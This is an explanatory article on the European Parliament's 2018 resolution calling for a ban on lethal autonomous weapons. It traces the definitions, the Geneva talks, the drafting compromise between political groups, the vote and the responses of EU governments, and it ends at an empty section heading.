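# The European Parliament's September 2018 resolution on lethal autonomous weapon systems

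## What the resolution says and what force it has

On 12 September 2018 the European Parliament, the EU's directly elected assembly, adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which campaigners call killer robots. The vote was 566 to 47, with 73 abstentions. Parliament asked the High Representative (the EU's foreign policy chief, then Federica Mogherini), the member states and the Council, where national ministers meet, to agree on a common position before a United Nations meeting that November. It also urged them to work towards talks on a treaty banning the weapons. Six of Parliament's eight political groups jointly tabled the text, according to the summary in the European Parliament's *Resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (2018). The resolution, P8_TA(2018)0341, is not binding.

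### The terms

Parliament defined a lethal autonomous weapon system as a weapon system without meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets. A small armed drone that soldiers release over a town to attack enemy fighters would meet this definition if its software classified a man in the street as a fighter and fired at him without any soldier having looked at him. The armed drones in wide use in 2018 did not meet it, because a remote pilot watched the video and decided when to fire. Psaledakis (2018) reported on the day of the vote that Human Rights Watch, a campaign group, nonetheless counted such drones as precursors and named the United States, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the United Kingdom among the countries moving closer to autonomous weapons.

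The critical functions are selecting a target and attacking it. A warship's close-in weapon system, an automatic gun used as a last defence against missiles, performs both when its radar picks out an incoming missile and the gun fires. A drone that flies itself around bad weather but waits for an operator to choose the target and release the weapon has considerable autonomy, but not in the critical functions.

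Meaningful human control is the degree of human judgement over the use of force that supporters of regulation want states to require. They disagree about what it consists of. If an operator watches a lorry for ten minutes, sees children climb into the back and calls off the strike, almost everyone would accept that as meaningful control. An operator who has three seconds to approve each of two hundred targets on a screen also takes part in every attack, but seems to exercise little judgement.

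### The Geneva talks up to August 2018

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. States add protocols to the convention to cover particular weapons, such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol or the start of negotiations on one.

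Since 2017 the formal talks have taken place in a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite the name, its members are state delegations. It met for ten days in 2018, in April and from 27 to 31 August, and the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the meetings. More than 80 parties to the convention took part, according to the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018).

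In August the delegations agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". Under these, international humanitarian law (which governs the conduct of war) applies fully to autonomous weapons. Humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to a machine. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use, and should consider the risk that hackers interfere with it or terrorists obtain it. Most of this repeats duties that states already had. None of the principles outlaws a previously lawful weapon, and the delegations adopted them without prejudging later discussions.

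The delegations left the harder questions open, including how to define the weapons. Some thought a working definition essential, while others thought the talks could go on without one. Some wanted to exclude existing weapons from the discussion, and others replied that the weapons under discussion already existed. They could not agree on whether certain systems, such as the close-in weapon system, fell within the group's mandate. Several delegations also objected to the word "lethal", because using a weapon that injures civilians or wrecks protected buildings can be illegal even if nobody is killed.

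They did not agree on a remedy either. Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol to one. Other proposals were for a political declaration, or for further work on the relation between operator and machine and on the legal review of new weapons. Another view was that existing law was enough. Conn (2018), in *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, reported that the United States, Russia, South Korea and Israel took the strongest stances against one. Under the consensus rule, any of the four could have blocked a ban alone. The group recommended another ten days of talks in 2019, on the same terms.

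It could only make recommendations. The Meeting of High Contracting Parties, the yearly gathering of the convention's member states, would decide in November 2018 whether the group should keep discussing or begin negotiating. Parliament made that meeting its deadline for a European position because the next such decision would be a year later.

### Parliament's earlier calls

Parliament had already taken a position on autonomous weapons in its resolution on armed drones, adopted on 27 February 2014 by 534 votes to 49. Most of that text dealt with drone strikes, but members also called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons which enable strikes to be carried out without human intervention", as quoted in Non-Proliferation eLearning's *The EU and emerging technologies*. The 2014 wording therefore covered only weapons that could strike without any human intervention. The operator with three seconds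 per target does intervene, so the weapon in that example would have fallen outside the 2014 wording, though it might fall within that of September 2018.

The next relevant call came on 5 July 2018, in a recommendation to the Council on the EU's position at the UN General Assembly. Members debated the Assembly session on 2 July, according to the minutes in the Official Journal of the European Union (2019), and adopted the recommendation three days later by 390 votes to 103, with 110 abstentions. They asked for an international ban on weapon systems that lack human control over the use of force, and for an urgent common position. The margin was much narrower than in 2014 or in September, but the recommendation covered the whole UN agenda, so members could have voted against it for reasons unrelated to weapons.

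The resolution's main demands were at least ten weeks old when Parliament adopted it in September 2018. It differed from earlier texts by dealing only with lethal autonomous weapon systems and by setting a date.

### The adopted text

European Parliament resolutions have a fixed form: a list of documents, then the reasons (each beginning with "whereas"), then the demands in numbered paragraphs.

The documents cited in the resolution include Parliament's earlier calls, the EU's statements in Geneva, and the Martens clause, an old provision of the law of war that keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" where no treaty covers their case. Parliament also cited a 2013 report to the UN by Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. His research was one of the resolution's main sources, according to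 the University of Pretoria's *UP Law research underpins resolution by European Parliament to ban killer robots* (2018).

The resolution then cites three open letters from the technology world. More than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics signed one in July 2015, and 116 founders of robotics and AI companies signed another in August 2017. In the most recent, 240 organisations and 3,089 individuals pledged never to develop, produce or use lethal autonomous weapons. CHAI's *European Parliament Passes Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* (2018), a notice from an AI safety research centre, presented the citation as recognition for people who study the risks of AI. The list of citations leans heavily towards supporters of a ban. It creates no duties, but it shows whose arguments the drafters had in front of them.

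Parliament defined lethal autonomous weapon systems early in the resolution's list of reasons. It noted that an unknown number of countries and companies were reportedly developing such weapons, ranging from missiles that can select particular targets to "learning machines with cognitive skills" that decide whom to fight, when and where. It excluded automated and remotely operated systems from the definition.

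Parliament then argued that these weapons could set off an uncontrolled arms race. It held that machines cannot make the judgements that the law of war requires of soldiers: telling fighters from civilians, weighing the military gain of an attack against the harm to civilians, and taking precautions to spare them. It also argued that humans must stay involved in decisions over life and death because they answer for them. Finally, it warned that badly written code or a cyber-attack by an enemy state or a non-state group could make a weapon malfunction.

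These reasons differ in kind. Bad code and hackers also threaten remotely piloted drones, but autonomy removes the person who might notice the fault before the weapon fires. Better engineering might in time weaken the argument about legal judgement, but not the argument about accountability, which holds however well the machine performs.

Parliament first called on the EU to expand its role in disarmament and non-proliferation. It then asked for the common position "as a matter of urgency" and before the November meeting. The position had to ensure meaningful human control over the critical functions of weapon systems, "including during deployment". That last phrase, which Conn quotes, matters because some delegations in Geneva had argued that humans already exercise control while they design and test a weapon. Such control alone would not satisfy Parliament's wording. Parliament also wanted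 the EU and its governments to speak with one voice in international forums, share best practices and take advice from experts, academics and civil society.

Parliament urged the High Representative, the Council and the member states to "work towards the start of international negotiations" for a binding ban on these weapons. This requires only effort, so a government can comply even if the negotiations never begin. Parliament also named no forum for the negotiations, which left room for a treaty outside the CCW. Governments had taken that route to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, when they could not reach consensus in Geneva.

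Parliament also stressed the importance of preventing the development and production of any such weapon. On 13 March 2018 it had adopted a negotiating position on the European Defence Industrial Development Programme that would have excluded autonomous weapons from EU funding. (The English summary misdates that position to 2013.) The programme was a forerunner of the European Defence Fund, which would pay for joint defence research and development from 2021, and Parliament now underlined its "willingness to adopt a similar position" on the later fund. The significance of that paragraph is easy to miss without looking up the March document. The Greens/EFA, the political group behind the initiative, wrote in *European Parliament to call for a ban on killer robots* (2018), a press release from the day before the vote, that no money from the European Defence Fund should go into research and development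 of killer robots.

In the last substantive paragraph, Parliament reassured the armed forces that none of the weapons EU forces then operated was a lethal autonomous weapon system. It also stated that weapons specifically designed to defend platforms, forces and populations against fast-moving threats such as missiles are not lethal autonomous weapon systems. The warship's close-in gun, on which the delegations in Geneva could not agree, is therefore outside the ban. Parliament added the condition that human operators should decide whether to engage an aircraft with people on board. It then instructed its President to send the resolution to the EU institutions, the national governments and parliaments, the UN and the Secretary General of NATO.

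### No definition of meaningful human control

The resolution does not define meaningful human control. The centre-right European People's Party had asked for a working definition in its own draft, the European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution* (2018), but the joint text omits the request. A lethal autonomous weapon system is by definition a weapon without meaningful human control, so what the ban covers depends almost entirely on how that term is defined.

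A munition might circle over an area for an hour, searching for enemy radar signals, and dive on whatever radar it finds, after an officer has chosen the area, the hour and the type of target. If those choices count as meaningful control, the weapon would be lawful under the ban Parliament wanted. If a human has to approve the particular radar, the ban would cover this weapon and many others. The words "individual targets" and "including during deployment" favour the stricter reading. Elsewhere, Parliament omitted "meaningful" and wrote only of weapons "lacking human control", and a few seconds at a screen might be enough human control to meet that standard.

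The statement about existing weapons favours the looser reading. Parliament described a range of autonomous weapons that began with missiles capable of selective targeting, then declared that EU forces had no autonomous weapons. These statements can both be true if EU forces own no such missiles, or if aiming and launching one counts as enough control. Parliament did not explain which it meant.

A government that defined autonomous weapons narrowly enough could support a ban without giving up any weapon it already had. According to the United Nations report, delegations in Geneva offered differing descriptions. One covers any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, while another covers only a system "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". Weapons of the first kind were arguably in service in 2018, but hardly anyone would have claimed to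 own one of the second. The German government, answering a question in the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, applied the term only to conceivable future systems that leave humans no say at all over life and death.

### Legal weight

The resolution is not legally binding, because it is not a regulation, directive or decision, the forms that binding EU law takes. Parliament adopted it under Rule 123(2) of its Rules of Procedure, which lets members end a debate on a statement by the High Representative with a vote on a text. Mogherini had made such a statement the day before. The procedure is quick because it needs no European Commission proposal or committee report. The Official Journal of the European Union (2019) published the text fifteen months later, on 23 December, in its series for information and notices, under the heading for resolutions, recommendations and opinions.

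Parliament also has little power over the EU's foreign and security policy, which the member governments make, usually by unanimity. Any one of them could therefore block the common position that Parliament wanted. The EU takes part in the Geneva talks but is not a party to the CCW. Decisions there require a consensus of the parties, which included each of the EU's 28 member states in 2018, so any party could block a treaty even if the EU governments agreed to seek one.

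Two days after the vote, officials circulated a document in the Council on the texts that the European Parliament had adopted that week, and invited the Council to take note. The resolution on autonomous weapons was twelfth on the list.

Parliament does have some influence. The EU treaties oblige the High Representative to consult it on the main choices of foreign policy and to see that its views receive due consideration. Members can also question her and hold debates. These duties and powers can make her explain herself, but she need not do what members ask.

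Parliament has real power over spending. It passes the EU's annual budget jointly with the Council, and the laws that set up the defence programmes need the agreement of both. The exclusion of autonomous weapons from the European Defence Fund was the one demand in the resolution that Parliament could press by withholding its consent until the Council gave way. The Council can also withhold its agreement. The members who put the question in the Bundestag wrote that negotiators in Brussels had declared EU funding for autonomous weapons possible in principle at the end of May 2018, less than three months after Parliament took its position against such funding. A rule on EU funds also covers only what the EU pays for, so a member state could develop such a weapon from its national defence budget without Parliament's agreement.

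## The case for a ban, the case for caution and the compromise

Parliament's political groups tabled seven motions on autonomous weapons before most of the groups agreed on a joint text. Nearly all the demands in that text match one of two drafts dated 5 September 2018. The Greens/EFA draft called for an international ban. The draft from the European People's Party, the largest group in Parliament, asked for a common EU position without a ban and warned that Europe could put itself at a disadvantage.

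### The two drafts

In *Resolutie van het Europees Parlement over autonome wapensystemen*, Bütikofer, Valero and colleagues (2018) argued for the Greens that autonomous weapons could greatly speed up fighting and start an unprecedented arms race. They cited the 2017 letter in which 116 company founders warned of wars too fast for humans to comprehend. The two dangers are connected because if one army's weapons choose targets in a second, human operators slow the other army down, and its generals have a reason to do without them.

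The Greens asked the High Representative, the member states and the Council to work for an international ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human intervention. They also wanted to prevent research, development and production of such weapons. They said the EU could strengthen its international standing by acting together on a basic question of military security.

*Motion for a resolution on autonomous weapon systems* (Gahler, Preda and colleagues, 2018), the People's Party draft, started from the claim that fully autonomous lethal weapons "do not yet exist". Its eleven signatories asked for a common position with provisions on meaningful human control over lethal force, but set no deadline and did not mention treaty negotiations. They wanted the EU to begin with working definitions, which they thought could help to shape international standards. They also insisted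 on rigorous legal and ethical training for the operators of future autonomous weapons, which implies that they expected such weapons to be used.

Both groups wanted a common position and some form of human control. They disagreed about whether to outlaw weapons without such control and about which weapons lacked it.

### A loitering munition and a ship's gun

The People's Party considered a weapon autonomous if its makers had specifically designed it to modify its own built-in logic, disregard its original tasking and change its rules of engagement, all without human interaction. It considered human control meaningful if an operator could change the weapon's task or end an attack to comply with the law of war. The Greens described the weapons they wanted to ban by their critical functions and wrote no separate definitions.

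A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose its software picks out a lorry on a road behind the front and the drone begins to dive, while an operator watches the video and can call off the attack.

By the People's Party's definition, this munition is not autonomous, because it is doing what its makers programmed it to do. The operator's control also counts as meaningful, because she can stop the dive. Read literally, the definition would still count her control as meaningful if she were watching six munitions and had four seconds for each, since it depends on what the system enables her to do. An operator who cannot tell whether the lorry holds shells or refugees is arguably in no position to comply with the law, but Gahler and the other signatories did not say how much she has to see, or for how long.

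The munition is a borderline case under the Greens' wording. The software chose the lorry, and the operator had only a chance to object. The ban covers the munition if meaningful intervention requires a person to choose the target, but not if letting the attack go ahead counts as a decision. The Greens also asked for human control over critical functions during the weapon's use, which suggests the stricter reading, but they did not settle the matter.

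If the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer stop the munition, and even the People's Party would have to accept that meaningful control has gone. Yet the munition is still not autonomous by the party's definition, because it has not rewritten its logic or disregarded its task. The party's draft thus leaves room for a weapon that is neither autonomous nor under meaningful human control. The adopted resolution rules this out because Parliament defined autonomous weapons by the lack of such control.

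A ship's missile defence shows the opposite problem. When the gun detects an incoming missile and fires by itself, nobody has selected the target, and a sailor may have no time to intervene. Read literally, the Greens' ban would cover the gun unless switching it on counted as meaningful intervention. The People's Party exempted such defensive weapons, though it hardly needed to, because a gun that shoots down missiles as programmed did not count as autonomous under its definition. The exemption matters much more in the joint text, which combined it with the Greens' approach.

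The People's Party's definition also made it easy to say that autonomous weapons did not exist, since no navy would knowingly order a gun that disregards its tasking. Broader definitions of autonomy covered many existing systems. A briefing from the British United Nations association, UNA-UK (2018), cited a count by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of at least 381 autonomous systems for defence purposes, 175 of them in weapon systems. Most of these were remote-controlled drones, however, so the count does not refute the People's Party, which defined autonomy differently.

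Governments also disagreed about definitions outside Geneva. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Parliamentary actions in Europe* records that in June 2018 the British defence ministry refused a parliamentary committee's request that it review its definition, which differed significantly from those used elsewhere. The definition the European Parliament chose in 2018 was still in use in 2025, when the European Student Think Tank's *Towards Comprehensive Regulation* relied on it, having found no definition in the documents that EU legislative bodies had adopted since July 2023.

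### The technological edge

The People's Party's main argument for caution was that Europe risked losing its technological edge and giving up possible advantages in future wars if the EU and its members accepted "too many self-imposed restrictions" while other major powers refused similar rules.

This argument depends on Europe restraining itself while its rivals do not. It therefore has little force against a treaty that the United States, Russia and China all join and obey, and more against one that they stay out of. Their staying out was a realistic prospect in 2018, given the opposition in Geneva, and none of the three had joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The argument also applies directly to the Greens' demands for restrictions on research and EU funding, which Europe could adopt alone.

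But this argument fits badly with the People's Party's own definition, because an army loses no useful advantage by giving up a weapon that disregards its orders. To put an army at a disadvantage, the restrictions would have to cover more ordinary weapons, such as the loitering munition, or the research behind them. The People's Party could reply that this was its concern, and that a ban drafted before anyone had agreed on definitions might cover much more than its supporters intended.

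The Greens could answer concerns about Europe's rivals in two ways. They could say that an international ban would bind the rivals too, which depends on the rivals agreeing, or that handing life-and-death decisions to a machine is wrong whoever else does it. Bodil Valero, a Swedish member and the group's security spokesperson, made the second argument in a Greens/EFA press release before the vote. Arms manufacturers would always look for profit in new weapons, she said, but autonomous weapons were "a step too far". Her argument addresses the moral question, but not how a defence minister should respond to an enemy who builds them anyway.

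### From seven motions to one text

The Greens started the process. They said they had pressed the other groups for months to agree to a debate and a resolution, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Heed the European Parliament's Call* also names them as the sponsor.

Parliament seems to have planned the debate for early July. Parltrack, a database that keeps earlier versions of Parliament's files, first gave the dates as 3 and 4 July and later changed them to 11 and 12 September. The Greens and the People's Party probably wrote most of the text of their drafts before the summer, which fits the earlier dates. Their drafts are numbered B8-0308 and B8-0309, while the other five motions run from B8-0355 to B8-0362. Both drafts cite the Geneva meetings of November 2017 and April 2018 but not the August one, and Parliament's UN recommendation of 2016 but not the one of 5 July 2018.

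Delaying the vote from July left governments about two months, instead of four, to agree on a position before the November meeting in Geneva. It also gave the negotiators newer material, and the joint text cites the August meeting, the July recommendation and the pledge by technology companies and researchers.

Parliament's rules allow groups to replace their separate motions with a joint one. The joint motion, RC-B8-0308/2018, kept the number of the Greens' motion. The table compares the two drafts with the text that Parliament adopted.

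| Subject | Greens | People's Party | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Work for an international ban | No ban | Work towards the start of negotiations on a legally binding ban |
| Common position | Urgent, before November 2018 | No deadline | Urgent, before November 2018 |
| What makes a weapon autonomous | No meaningful human intervention in selecting and attacking targets | Ability to change its logic, tasking and rules of engagement | No meaningful human control over selecting and attacking individual targets |
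| What makes control meaningful | No definition | Operator can change the task or end the attack | No definition |
| Activities to prevent | Research, development and production | None | Development and production |
| Defensive weapons | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| EU defence money | Exclusion, as in March 2018 | No demand | Exclusion, as in March 2018 |
| Technological edge | Not mentioned | Warning against too many restrictions | Not mentioned |

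The Greens prevailed on the ban, the deadline, the funding and how to identify an autonomous weapon. They accepted softer wording on the treaty, since working towards the start of negotiations requires less of a government than working for a ban. In return, the text specified a legally binding instrument. The wording on human control became stricter. The Greens had asked for human control over critical functions "during" the use of a weapon, while the joint text requires "meaningful" control "including during deployment", so governments must also consider the stages before deployment.

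The People's Party lost its definitions, its warning and its paragraph on training. Its gains mostly protected existing forces. The German text in *Amtsblatt C 433 der Europäischen Union* (2019) confirms that paragraph 6 of the adopted resolution includes the party's exemption for defensive weapons and its condition about aircraft with people on board. The paragraph also includes the party's assurance that European forces had no autonomous weapons, but leaves out the same assurance about the weapons of Europe's allies, so Parliament avoided making that claim about American weapons.

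The People's Party had not asked for a ban, but its draft also supplied some of the reasoning for one. The resolution's passage on human accountability for lethal decisions and its exclusion of automated and remotely operated systems both come almost word for word from that draft.

The Greens' biggest concession was on research. In the adopted text, Parliament notes that countries and companies are researching autonomous weapons, but calls for preventing only their development and production. Research also appears in the paragraph on EU funding, which covers the planned defence research programme.

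Some of the joint text comes from neither draft, including the Holy See's call for a ban, the warnings about faulty code and cyber-attacks, and the claim that machines cannot apply the law of war as humans do. These additions mostly strengthen the case for a ban. Parliament's press release gave more prominence to the Greens' side of the compromise. According to the Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *European Parliament calls for killer robot ban* (2018), the release's three key points were human accountability, the question of human control and the need for an international ban, and did not include the exemption for defensive weapons.

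### Which groups signed

The European Parliament's English and French summaries differ on who tabled the joint text. The English one lists six groups: the People's Party, the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal ALDE group, the Greens, the left-wing GUE/NGL and the Eurosceptic EFDD. The French one, *Résolution sur les systèmes d'armes autonomes* (2018), adds the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a group to the right of the People's Party that included the British Conservatives.

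The English list is probably right. *European Parliament defends ban on autonomous weapons systems*, a report on the vote by the Brussels news agency Agence Europe, names the same six groups. Parltrack credits many members with two motions, presumably their own group's and the joint one, but credits Charles Tannock, the only Conservative on its list, with one. That is weak evidence by itself, because the list omits several people who certainly signed motions, including Bütikofer. Still, the simplest explanation is that the Conservatives tabled one of the seven separate motions but did not join the compromise, and that whoever wrote the French summary counted every group that had tabled a motion.

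### The debate of 11 September

Members debated the subject with Mogherini the day before the vote. She wanted weapons to remain under human control. Psaledakis reported that most speakers supported the resolution and treated autonomous weapons as a matter of human rights and humanitarian law. The doubters raised two objections.

Some feared that legislation could hold back artificial intelligence for everyday use. The worry has a technical basis, since the software that detects pedestrians for a car's brakes has much in common with the software that detects soldiers for a drone. But a ban on a kind of weapon does not ban its components, so a carmaker could go on improving its cameras. A ban on research would have been harder to limit to weapons, because early work on recognising objects may not yet have a specific purpose. The negotiators had already met much of this objection by leaving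 research out of the paragraph on prevention, whether or not that was their reason. Mogherini answered that Europe could explore the possibilities of artificial intelligence and still guarantee respect for international law.

Other members stressed the security risk if the EU banned the weapons and others did not. They were raising the People's Party's argument about the technological edge, which the joint text had dropped. The resolution partly addresses this concern because it calls for international negotiations, not a ban by the EU alone. Parliament did not say what Europe should do if those negotiations failed or if the major military powers refused to join the resulting treaty.

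### The vote

Parliament voted on the resolution on 12 September. Of the 686 members who took part, 566 (82.5 per cent) voted in favour, 6.9 per cent voted against and 10.6 per cent abstained. Excluding abstentions, support was 92 per cent.

The roll-call annex to the European Parliament's *Minutes of proceedings* (2018) lists only one vote on the resolution, on the text as a whole. If members also voted on amendments or individual paragraphs, their names were not recorded. The 566 votes in favour therefore don't show which parts of the text each member supported. A member of the People's Party who cared mainly about the exemption for missile defences and a Green who wanted to ban research as well would both have had to vote for the same text.

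The totals do not show how each group divided. The six groups on the English list held roughly 620 of Parliament's 751 seats, so 566 votes in favour is about what would be expected if most of their members attended and followed the group line. The Conservatives, the far-right Europe of Nations and Freedom group and the members without a group held about 130 seats, close to the 120 members who opposed the text or abstained. These may not be the same people, because members of the European Parliament are free to ignore their group. EFDD was especially divided, since it contained both Italy's Five Star Movement and the UK Independence Party.

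It is also unclear from the vote totals why 120 members did not support the resolution. Some may have shared the worries about civilian research or military rivals. Others may have found the exemption too generous, or opposed a larger EU role in defence, whatever they thought about the weapons.

The ban did not depend on the People's Party's votes. Even if all of the group's roughly 220 members had voted for the text and then switched sides, it would have passed by about 346 to 267, assuming that nobody else changed their vote. A harsher text might have lost the Greens the support of other groups, so their original draft might not have passed. But the concessions to the People's Party probably did more to widen the majority than to create it. A wide majority was useful because Parliament was asking 28 governments to adopt a position that any one of them could block, and many of those governments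 belonged to the same political family as the People's Party.

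## How the EU's foreign service, governments and campaigners responded

In the debate on 11 September, before Parliament voted, Mogherini agreed that humans must control the use of lethal force, but she did not back a treaty to ban autonomous weapons. Austria was the only one of the EU's 28 governments calling for such a treaty. Campaigners and researchers welcomed the resolution, mostly because they hoped it would put pressure on the other 27.

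### Mogherini's speech

Mogherini told members that artificial intelligence was "starting to be weaponised" and that drones could soon kill without anyone pulling a trigger. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2018) contains both her speeches in full. She compared the AI researchers warning about weapons with the nuclear scientists who turned against the bomb after the Second World War. She argued that if governments agreed on limits to military AI, scientists could do their work without fearing that others would use it to harm innocent people.

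She acknowledged that member states held "different views on some issues", but they agreed that any use of force must comply with international law. Their position at the UN was that humans should make the decisions on lethal force and keep "sufficient control" over the weapons.

In her closing speech she explained why she would not start with a treaty. She said governments should first work out what they wanted to achieve, and she hoped agreement on the forum and the type of instrument would follow. Otherwise they might produce "an empty instrument that is not supported by the most relevant actors". For example, if Austria, Brazil and sixty other countries signed a ban while the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, the treaty would bind mostly countries that had no plans to build the weapons.

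Ray Acheson, who reported on the Geneva talks for the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, had answered a similar argument two weeks earlier in *New law needed now* (Acheson, 2018). Acheson pointed out that governments had also called bans on landmines and cluster munitions premature, and thought treaties were the best way to stigmatise a weapon, which could matter even to countries that never sign. That is a reasonable reply to the worry about an empty treaty, though it is hard to know in advance how much stigma would restrain a major military power.

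Mogherini's plan also depended on governments being able to define human control. Neena Gill, a British Labour MEP, asked her how the foreign service defined meaningful human control and how much of it was necessary. Mogherini replied that even the definition of the weapons was "not fully clear yet" and that technical work had to come first. She could hardly have given a definition that the member states had not agreed on, but her answer left MEPs with little idea of what the EU was asking for in Geneva.

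She also made the August talks sound more successful than they were. She said the experts had stressed that all weapons "must always remain under human control", but the guiding principles in the United Nations report require only human responsibility and a responsible chain of command. A commander could arguably meet that standard and still let a weapon choose its own targets for an hour. Mogherini also called the CCW "the appropriate framework" for regulation. The delegations had agreed only that it was "an appropriate framework", which leaves more room for a treaty negotiated elsewhere.

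### The Global Tech Panel

Mogherini started the Global Tech Panel, a group of technology leaders, investors and civil society figures who advised her on foreign policy. It first met in Brussels in June 2018, and one of its two main themes was autonomous weapons. The EEAS page *Global Tech Panel* lists Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, among the members. Mogherini told Parliament that some members had been among the most vocal experts on these weapons.

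The panel partly met Parliament's request that the EU take advice from experts and civil society. EUobserver's *Mogherini's tech experts talk more freely in secret* reported that the panel's 14 members met in private and the foreign service kept no minutes, so it is difficult to say what advice they gave. One member said the secrecy helped the discussion. Mogherini also promised to raise the issue of autonomous weapons with defence ministers, and panel members discussed it with them in 2019.

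### Did the resolution reflect the EU's position?

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, which Mogherini headed, summed up the EU's position after the debate in four points:

- International law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to all weapon systems.
- Humans must make the decisions on lethal force, control the weapons they use and remain accountable.
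- The CCW is the appropriate framework for regulating these weapons.
- Policy measures should not hamper civilian research, including research on AI.

According to the EEAS's *Autonomous weapons must remain under human control, Mogherini says at European Parliament* (2018), the resolution "reflected" this position, which Mogherini had set out in her speech.

EU diplomats had already taken this position at the Geneva meeting on 27 August. They said that humans must stay in control of the development, deployment and use of military AI, that the CCW was the relevant forum, and that the talks should not hold back civilian research. In the same statement, published by the EEAS as *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2018), they called on governments to prevent "harmful applications" but did not say which applications were harmful or how to prevent them. In a separate statement that day,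 also published by the EEAS, they said that automated and remotely operated systems did not count as lethal autonomous weapons. The foreign service seems to have overlooked this in September, when it introduced its four points with the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as drones", although most drones had remote pilots.

The resolution cannot have taken much from Mogherini's speech, because the groups had written their drafts before she gave it, but it probably drew on the EU's earlier statements. In April EU diplomats had said that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not exist yet, that automated and remotely operated systems fell outside the category, and that humans must remain accountable for decisions over life and death (EEAS, *Group of Governmental Experts Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2018). The People's Party's draft made the same points, cited the EU's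 statements, and supplied the resolution's wording on remote operation and accountability.

So the claim is fair on human control and international law, but the four points leave out the treaty, the November deadline and the exclusion from EU funding. The foreign service also wanted to keep the talks in the CCW, while Parliament had left the choice of forum open. The foreign service came closest to supporting a ban further down the same page, where it called for regulation "that defines the prohibited aspects of such technology", but it did not say whether it meant a treaty, national laws or something else.

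The foreign service could speak in Geneva only for what all 28 governments accepted, so it had a good reason not to call for a treaty. But it hid the main disagreement between Parliament and the governments by saying that the resolution reflected the EU's position, when it could have said that Parliament wanted to go further.

### Where the member states stood

The table draws on *Crunch Time* (Daan Kayser and Alice Beck, 2018), which collects European governments' statements from the April and August talks, and on a summary of national positions that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published in September. Kayser and Beck compiled the statements for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that belongs to the campaign. The campaign's summary is the source for the Dutch position, Ireland's view of a treaty and the difference between French and German aims.

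| Government | Preferred outcome | View of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Treaty negotiations | Humans control target selection and attack, and can intervene |
| Germany | Political declaration, then new law | Sufficient control over critical functions |
| France | Political declaration as the end goal | Commanders set the limits of the mission; contact with the weapon can be intermittent |
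| Belgium | Political declaration, with legal options left open | Control through design and during use |
| Ireland | No treaty negotiations yet | Effective control over the use of force |
| Estonia | Further work on existing law | Control adds up across design, testing, deployment and command |
| Netherlands | No new law | Good programming before deployment is enough |

Austria argued for a treaty partly because it considered the existing safeguard weak. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new weapon is lawful, but each state does its own checking, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. Austria thought a treaty would give them a common standard. It also argued that a rule about human control would hold up better as technology changed than a list of forbidden machines, and that states should agree on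 the rule before the weapons reached the battlefield.

Estonia was not convinced that a new treaty was necessary, because it did not think autonomous functions made a weapon inherently unlawful. It argued that operators can sometimes control force better by giving up some of their control, as with precision-guided munitions. A bomb that steers itself may well hit the right building more often than an unguided one, but a person has still chosen the building, so the example supports autonomous steering better than autonomous targeting. According to the campaign, Italy was also content with existing rules and wanted the Geneva talks to analyse the potential benefits of autonomy.

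France called a treaty neither realistic nor desirable, even though it saw no military use for autonomous weapons as it defined them. Its definition covered only systems that no human supervises after activation, that answer to no chain of command and that can change their own rules, so a ban on them would not have limited its forces. France's stated reason was that states could not agree on what the weapons were. It may also have feared that negotiators would choose a broader definition that covered weapons it did want. Ana Gomes, a Portuguese Socialist, hinted at this in the debate when she described France and the United Kingdom as reluctant and mentioned their experimental combat drones, nEUROn and Taranis. UNA-UK reported that Britain had told the August meeting it was not prepared to move to a negotiating mandate.

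The declaration that France and Germany proposed would have committed governments to human accountability, sufficient human control and human decisions on the use of lethal force. Belgium considered this the most realistic way forward, and Bulgaria called it an interim step. Acheson doubted that it was realistic, because the United States and Russia had rejected a declaration as well as a treaty. This seems to be the proposal's weakest point, since governments that gave up on a treaty to win consensus had no consensus for a declaration either. They could have issued a declaration outside the CCW, but supporters of a treaty could have negotiated one outside it too.

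A common position required every member state to agree. Germany, and perhaps Austria, could have accepted a declaration as a step towards a treaty, but France did not want a treaty. If the EU had endorsed a declaration as the final goal, Austria would have had to drop its own proposal. The governments could all have signed a text that left open whether a treaty should follow, but they would then have ignored Parliament's request for negotiations on a ban. At least five member states (Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Denmark and Hungary) made no national statement at either meeting in 2018, so it is hard to guess which side they would have taken.

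Agreement on human control looked easier. PAX found that European states all wanted human control over the use of force and generally accepted a "red line" beyond which autonomy in weapons was unacceptable, but they had not agreed where the line was. If a munition lost radio contact for ten minutes and attacked a vehicle during that time, France might have accepted the attack if a commander had set the limits of the mission, and the Netherlands if the software was good enough. Austria would have had more reason to object, because it stressed the possibility of intervening. Parliament's phrase "including during deployment" would have required governments to settle such cases, and the Dutch position as the campaign described it does not seem to satisfy it.

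### Campaigners and researchers

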